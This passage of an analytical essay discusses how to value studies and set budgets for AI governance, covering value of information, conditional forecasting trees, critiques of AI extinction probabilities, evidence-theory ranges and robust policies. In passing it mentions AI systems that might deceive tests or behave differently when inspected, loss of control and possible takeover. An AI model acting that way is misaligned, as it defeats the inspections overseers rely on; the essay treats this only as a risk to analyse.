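Real studies are less reliable. If this one were right 90% of the time, a favourable result would raise the programme's expected value to 0.9 × $250 billion = $225 billion. Funding the programme would then gain $25 billion on average, and the result would be favourable half the time, so the study would be worth $12.5 billion. If the study were right only 80% of the time, a favourable result would raise the expected value to $200 billion, which is exactly what the programme costs. The government would then have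 no reason to prefer funding the programme to rejecting it, so the study would be worth nothing, even though its result would be informative.

The value of a study also depends on the programme's price. If the programme cost $100 billion, the government should fund it even without a study, for an average gain of $25 billion. A perfect study would raise the average gain to $75 billion by saving the $100 billion whenever the programme was going to fail, so the study would be worth $50 billion. If the programme cost $300 billion, no result could justify funding it, so even a perfect study would have no value.

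A study also takes time. If waiting a year for the answer lowered the value of a successful programme from $250 billion to $225 billion, certainty would be worth only $12.5 billion. If a longer wait lowered it to $200 billion, certainty would be worth nothing. In such cases, a pilot may be the best kind of study because it can start changing governance while showing whether the full programme would work.

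### Conditional trees

A funder needs a way to choose between many possible studies. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method it calls **conditional trees**, which looks for earlier events that would change people's estimates of how likely a later event is. The later event was AI causing human extinction by 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of public forecasting questions based on the study, defines extinction as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000.

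The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and asked which events would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of extinction if each event happened and if it did not. One question was whether AI companies' revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years until 2030. Another, directly about governance, was whether there would be an AI catastrophe by 2050 followed by an inadequate response.

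A question is more informative the further its answer would move a forecast, on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%. One event has a 20% chance of happening, and the forecaster would move to 30% if it happened and 5% if it did not. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Learning whether the event happened would move the estimate by an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. A second event has a 50% chance of happening and would move the estimate only to 11% or 9%, an average of 1 point, so the forecaster would learn more about extinction risk by following the first event.

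The institute compared its questions with the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the conditional trees were on average nine times as informative. This is encouraging, but the comparison relies on eight people's views about what would change their minds, and the most active questions may not be the platforms' best. The result also can't show that the forecasters' updated estimates would be accurate.

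People may also connect events in very different ways. An expert who thinks extinction depends mainly on whether tests can expose deceptive AI may get little from a list of questions about revenue and competition. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's breakdown of the problem. Doing so could reveal whether the two people disagree about the facts or about which facts matter.

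The most informative question about extinction may not be the most useful one for a budget. An event that raised the risk by the same number of points at every governance level would not change the value of shifting a point of weight from weak to strong governance. Suppose instead that inspectors in a trial fail to find hidden AI chips, and this raises the risk under strong governance in the invented table from 5% to 25%. The overall risk would rise by only 3 points, because strong governance has a weight of 15%. But the gap between weak and strong governance would shrink from 25 points to 5, and the value of shifting a point of weight would fall from $250 billion to $50 billion.

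A tree for governance would therefore need four forecasts for each event: the risk under weak governance and under strong governance, each with and without the event. It would also need questions about whether money can change governance, such as whether a legislature will pass a licensing law if a campaign spends a given sum. The institute's published questions are about extinction as a whole, so they can help a funder learn how dangerous AI is but not how much a particular programme would achieve.

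### Whether anyone has set a budget this way

Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Bostrom cite no government or grant-maker that has used a governance risk gap to set a budget. In the closest government practice in their work, US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation, for example, can multiply that value by the number of deaths it expects a rule to prevent, which it can estimate from years of accident records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes.

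GiveWell, which recommends charities and has also studied larger global risks, has considered the question in less exact terms. It once examined whether faster progress towards advanced AI would make a global catastrophe more or less likely, and expected the answer to affect its priorities in scientific research and, to a lesser extent, in work on catastrophic risks. But it called its ability to predict such things "highly limited", and its introduction to the topic gives no probability and no grant size based on one.

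The Future Fund, whose contest Bates entered, went further by tying its priorities to the probability of an AI catastrophe. But it used a single overall probability, with no separate figures for weak and strong governance. To set a governance budget, it would still have needed to know how much of the risk governance could remove and how much its grants would help bring that governance about.

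## Two arguments against using these probabilities in policy

Flaws in the probabilities used to estimate a risk gap also affect any budget based on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these flaws are serious enough that governments should not use such probabilities at all. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks analysts should ask experts for more than a single probability, because one number hides how much an expert doesn't know.

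Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using forecasts, though not to forecasting as research or as a private guide for companies. They reason that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number alone does not provide one. In their view, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a theory, or by citing a good forecasting record. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

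Both arguments criticize estimates of the level of risk. A risk gap compares the risk in two cases, so some of their points apply to it less strongly and at least one applies more strongly.

### Past events and theories

An insurer prices a driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. No one has seen a very large asteroid hit Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that connects size to frequency. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

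There is historical evidence on how much governance reduces other risks. An analyst could study how far licensing reduced deaths from aircraft or medicines, and might find that strong rules prevented half of them. But that figure is a proportion, and setting a budget requires the difference in percentage points between the probability of catastrophe under weak and strong governance. Even the proportion may not carry over to AI, because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might behave differently when it is being inspected.

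Estimating how much a policy changes the risk also takes less theory than estimating the risk itself, because halving the probability of one premise in Carlsmith's chain halves the overall risk, whatever the probabilities of the other premises. But this holds only if the policy has no side effects, and the cap on American companies in Gan's simulation did have them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give their own reasons to expect harmful side effects. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on publishing model weights. They argue that if only a few companies may offer models, thousands of applications will share the same flaws, much as computer worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. Only those companies' staff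 would have the access that deep safety research requires. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a licensing law would increase the danger, the risk gap for this kind of strong governance is negative. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes their claim by analogy, arguing that after a terrorist attack, a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Either way, a row labelled "strong governance" is too broad to capture this dispute, because it could include both a licensing law and the better cyber defences for hospitals that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

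### Checking the forecasters

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI differ by a factor of more than 100. A good record on other questions does little to show whom to trust, because skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at a very different one. For example, few people would believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year just because the forecaster had called many elections correctly.

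Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it exactly. The other does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts before the exact forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

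That conclusion is too strong. The two forecasters in the argument answer questions about different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If both answer the same questions, the same scoring rule needs roughly 100,000 questions to tell them apart, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A determined organiser could run such a test, but passing it would not show that someone can judge the probability of an event as unusual as AI extinction.

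This problem is worse for a risk gap, because nobody will ever observe the outcome under the levels of governance that don't come about. Some errors partly cancel when the risks are compared. A forecaster who exaggerates every risk tenfold reports a gap ten times too large but gets the ratio between the risks right. But a forecaster who never goes below 1% can miss the gap entirely. If the true risks were 0.5% under weak governance and 0.1% under strong governance, this forecaster would report 1% for both and wrongly conclude that governance doesn't change the risk.

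Researchers can at least test forecasts of what smaller policies do. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts and so doesn't require waiting for the outcome. In trials that included forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it overcomes the lack of similar events, and they worry that forecasters would copy the published medians of earlier tournaments.

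They also suspect that most estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which discourages very low estimates. They acknowledge that there are also reasons why estimates might be too low, but don't pursue these because, in their view, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. A similar selection effect could distort estimates of the gap, since people who choose careers in governance may overrate what it can do.

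### Decisions without stated numbers

A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has a model of the future, and that leaving out the numbers only makes the model harder to examine. Words such as "negligible" are also open to different interpretations. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases for likelihood meant, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so the product manager asks "by how much?"

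Whether refusing to act is right also depends on the size of the risk gap. Suppose a law would cost $100 billion and would certainly turn weak governance into strong, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Rejecting the law as too expensive makes sense only if the risk gap is below 0.1 percentage points, whether or not the officials who reject it have thought about that figure.

Stating probabilities as numbers also exposes contradictions that words like "tiny", "unlikely" and "more worried" would hide. The Metaculus reply contains one. It describes a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the attack scenario alone contributes ten times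 the sceptic's total.

The AI Futures Project adds that governments already deal with risks that lack good reference classes. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to plan for because several assumptions about its spread were still unproven. The project objects to treating great uncertainty about a danger as a reason to act as if the danger didn't exist. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if the forecasts are so unreliable, the two can't be confident that restrictions would backfire.

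Narayanan and Kapoor can answer part of this. They largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object to the quality of these particular estimates. Finding the threshold at which a decision changes doesn't show whether the true value is above or below it. In the example, an official who learns that the law is worthwhile at any gap above 0.1 points still has to find out whether the gap is that large, and writing down a guess doesn't provide evidence. They also think no calculation can measure the wrong of restricting people on grounds those people could reasonably reject. They would rather choose policies that don't depend on these probabilities.

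This is a good argument against setting a budget from one person's table. It is weaker against restrictions in particular, because leaving AI unrestricted also imposes a risk on people who could reasonably reject it. Probabilities could still have a more modest use, since a government deciding on a law may need to know only whether the gap exceeds some threshold, and a rough range can sometimes establish that.

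### A die with unseen sides

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates its alternative with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. Three similar-sounding questions about the next roll have different answers.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |
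| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | 1/6 | Only one side in six definitely has a star |
| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 | Only two sides in six definitely lack one |

Lohn calls the 1/6 **Belief** and the 4/6 **Plausibility**, terms from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. The gap between them comes from ignorance about the unseen sides. If you saw all six, both would equal the ordinary probability. He thinks the uncertainty is mostly randomness in problems such as routine cyberattacks, where analysts have statistics, and mostly ignorance in existential risk from AI.

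An expert's view then takes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N), which ignores I entirely. Very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same probability, as in these examples from the brief:

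| Certain it will happen, certain it won't, ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |
| 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |

The experts in the top two rows would both answer "25%" in a survey, although one claims to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. The bottom two experts' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but both experts see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know.

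Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts could also give C, N and the amount of ignorance directly. If an expert gives only a probability and a Plausibility, an analyst can calculate all three. For example, if the probability is 20% and the Plausibility is 60%, N is 0.4. C must then be 0.1, because 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and the remaining 0.5 is ignorance.

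An analyst who doubts an expert can shift some of the weight in the expert's answer to ignorance. For example, treating the expert as 30% reliable changes [0.2, 0.8, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], where the last number is the weight on ignorance.

The brief then gives three ways to combine experts' estimates. Two of them, **Dempster's rule** and **Yager's rule**, are for experts with independent evidence. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and another assigns 20% and 80%. Both rules multiply the matching answers, which gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 against. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where the experts' answers contradict each other. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so the figure for catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

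**Logarithmic pooling** is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. It takes the geometric mean of their answers for each of the three numbers and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
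| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, with each expert 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Belief ranges from 3 to 32% even though the experts' figures for catastrophe stay the same. Much of that difference depends on what the experts meant by the rest of their answers, so it is worth asking them. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats their answers as two independent pieces of evidence against a catastrophe. That could suit two witnesses who saw different things, but AI experts mostly read the same papers, so logarithmic pooling is usually a safer way to combine their answers.

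Lohn admits that the combination rules sometimes give strange results, that experts have had more practice with probabilities than with Belief and Plausibility, and that people answering his questions still have to quantify what they can't know. His method does let an expert with no reference class and no theory answer honestly by reporting ignorance close to 1. But policymakers can't set a budget from a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%. Lohn expects that high Plausibility might lead governments to act more aggressively, and Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object to restrictions justified mainly by ignorance.

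### Ranges for weak and strong governance

An analyst can also ask Lohn's questions separately for each governance level. Suppose an expert gives [0.10, 0.50, 0.40] for weak governance and [0.01, 0.80, 0.19] for strong. If we treat Belief and Plausibility as the lower and upper limits of the risk, the risk is between 10 and 50% under weak governance and between 1 and 20% under strong. (Lohn warns that they don't always work as limits, especially after an analyst has combined conflicting answers from several experts.) The 30% and 5% in the original invented table fall within these ranges.

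The smallest possible gap is 10 − 20 = −10 points, and the largest is 50 − 1 = 49 points. Based on the ranges alone, strong governance could make the world somewhat more dangerous or much safer.

The negative end combines the lowest risk under weak governance with the highest risk under strong governance. Someone who holds both views must think that AI is fairly safe when poorly governed and that good governance would double the danger. A policy could backfire that way, but a person would need a specific reason to believe it would. The analyst can't tell from two separate ranges whether the expert has such a reason, and so should also ask what share of the risk strong governance would remove.

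Suppose the answer is at least half. Then the risk under strong governance is at most half the risk under weak governance, and the gap is at least the other half. Since the risk under weak governance is at least 10%, the gap is at least 5 points. Other answers give other minimums:

| Judgement about strong governance | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 points | 49 points |
| It is no more dangerous than weak governance | 0 points | 49 points |
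| It removes at least a tenth of the risk | 1 point | 49 points |
| It removes at least half | 5 points | 49 points |
| It removes at least nine tenths | 9 points | 49 points |

If strong governance removes even a tenth of the risk, that establishes the direction of the effect. But none of the judgements lowers the upper limit, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain. With a $100 trillion loss and at least half the risk removed, a point of weight is worth between $50 billion and $490 billion under the budget rule. A programme that costs $10 billion for each point of weight it shifts is worthwhile anywhere in that range, but one that costs $200 billion per point is worthwhile only if the gap exceeds 20 points, which the ranges can't establish.

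The minimum gap also depends on the 10% floor for weak governance, which Narayanan and Kapoor would reject. If the floor were 0.01%, halving the risk would guarantee a gap of only 0.005 points, worth $50 million per point of weight. The $10 billion programme would no longer be a safe choice, although strong governance would still reduce the risk. The judgement about the ratio also needs evidence and should concern a particular policy. An expert might reasonably believe that compulsory audits remove at least a tenth of the risk but have no idea whether a ban on open models raises or lowers it.

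### Policies that pay off under most estimates

A policy is robust if it helps, or at least does no harm, when the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. Some policies are robust because they are worth having even if AI never causes a catastrophe. If better cyber defences for hospitals cost $2 billion and prevent $3 billion in damage from ordinary attacks, a government can fund them without estimating extinction risk.

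*AI as Normal Technology* lists many candidate policies, which Narayanan and Kapoor group under "resilience", society's capacity to absorb and recover from shocks. They include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, adds measures that help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

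People who expect AI to be far more dangerous support much of the same list. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models during and after training. They agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also want governments to watch for rapid AI improvements that a company keeps secret. Narayanan and Kapoor see these rules mainly as a way to learn how people use and misuse an ordinary technology, while their co-authors think the rules might give the first warning of a takeover.

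Agreement has not been enough to get the policies adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers. They blame the slow legislative process and the need for many agencies to cooperate on resilience, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree.

Robustness also isn't enough to decide every case. The next table gives invented values for two policies, compared with doing nothing, in a world where AI poses little danger and in one where it poses great danger.

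| Policy (invented example) | Value if the danger is small | Value if the danger is large |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Strict licensing | −$100 billion | $400 billion |

Audits and reports are better than nothing in both worlds, so a government can adopt them without knowing which world is real. Licensing is not robust in this way, because it does harm if the danger is small. If licensing has the same value with or without audits, adding it has a positive expected value whenever the chance of the dangerous world exceeds 20%. At 20%, the expected gain (0.20 × $400 billion) equals the expected loss (0.80 × $100 billion). A government that adopts only robust policies therefore acts as if the chance were below 20%, which is the kind of unstated number the Metaculus reply described.

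The two sides' goals conflict most clearly over publishing the weights of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because it spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend caution and a readiness to change course. The AI Futures Project, which describes the pair as "maybe 75% allies", says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone, and expects companies' own systems to become dangerous before open models do. It would weigh the remaining trade-offs in light of the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.
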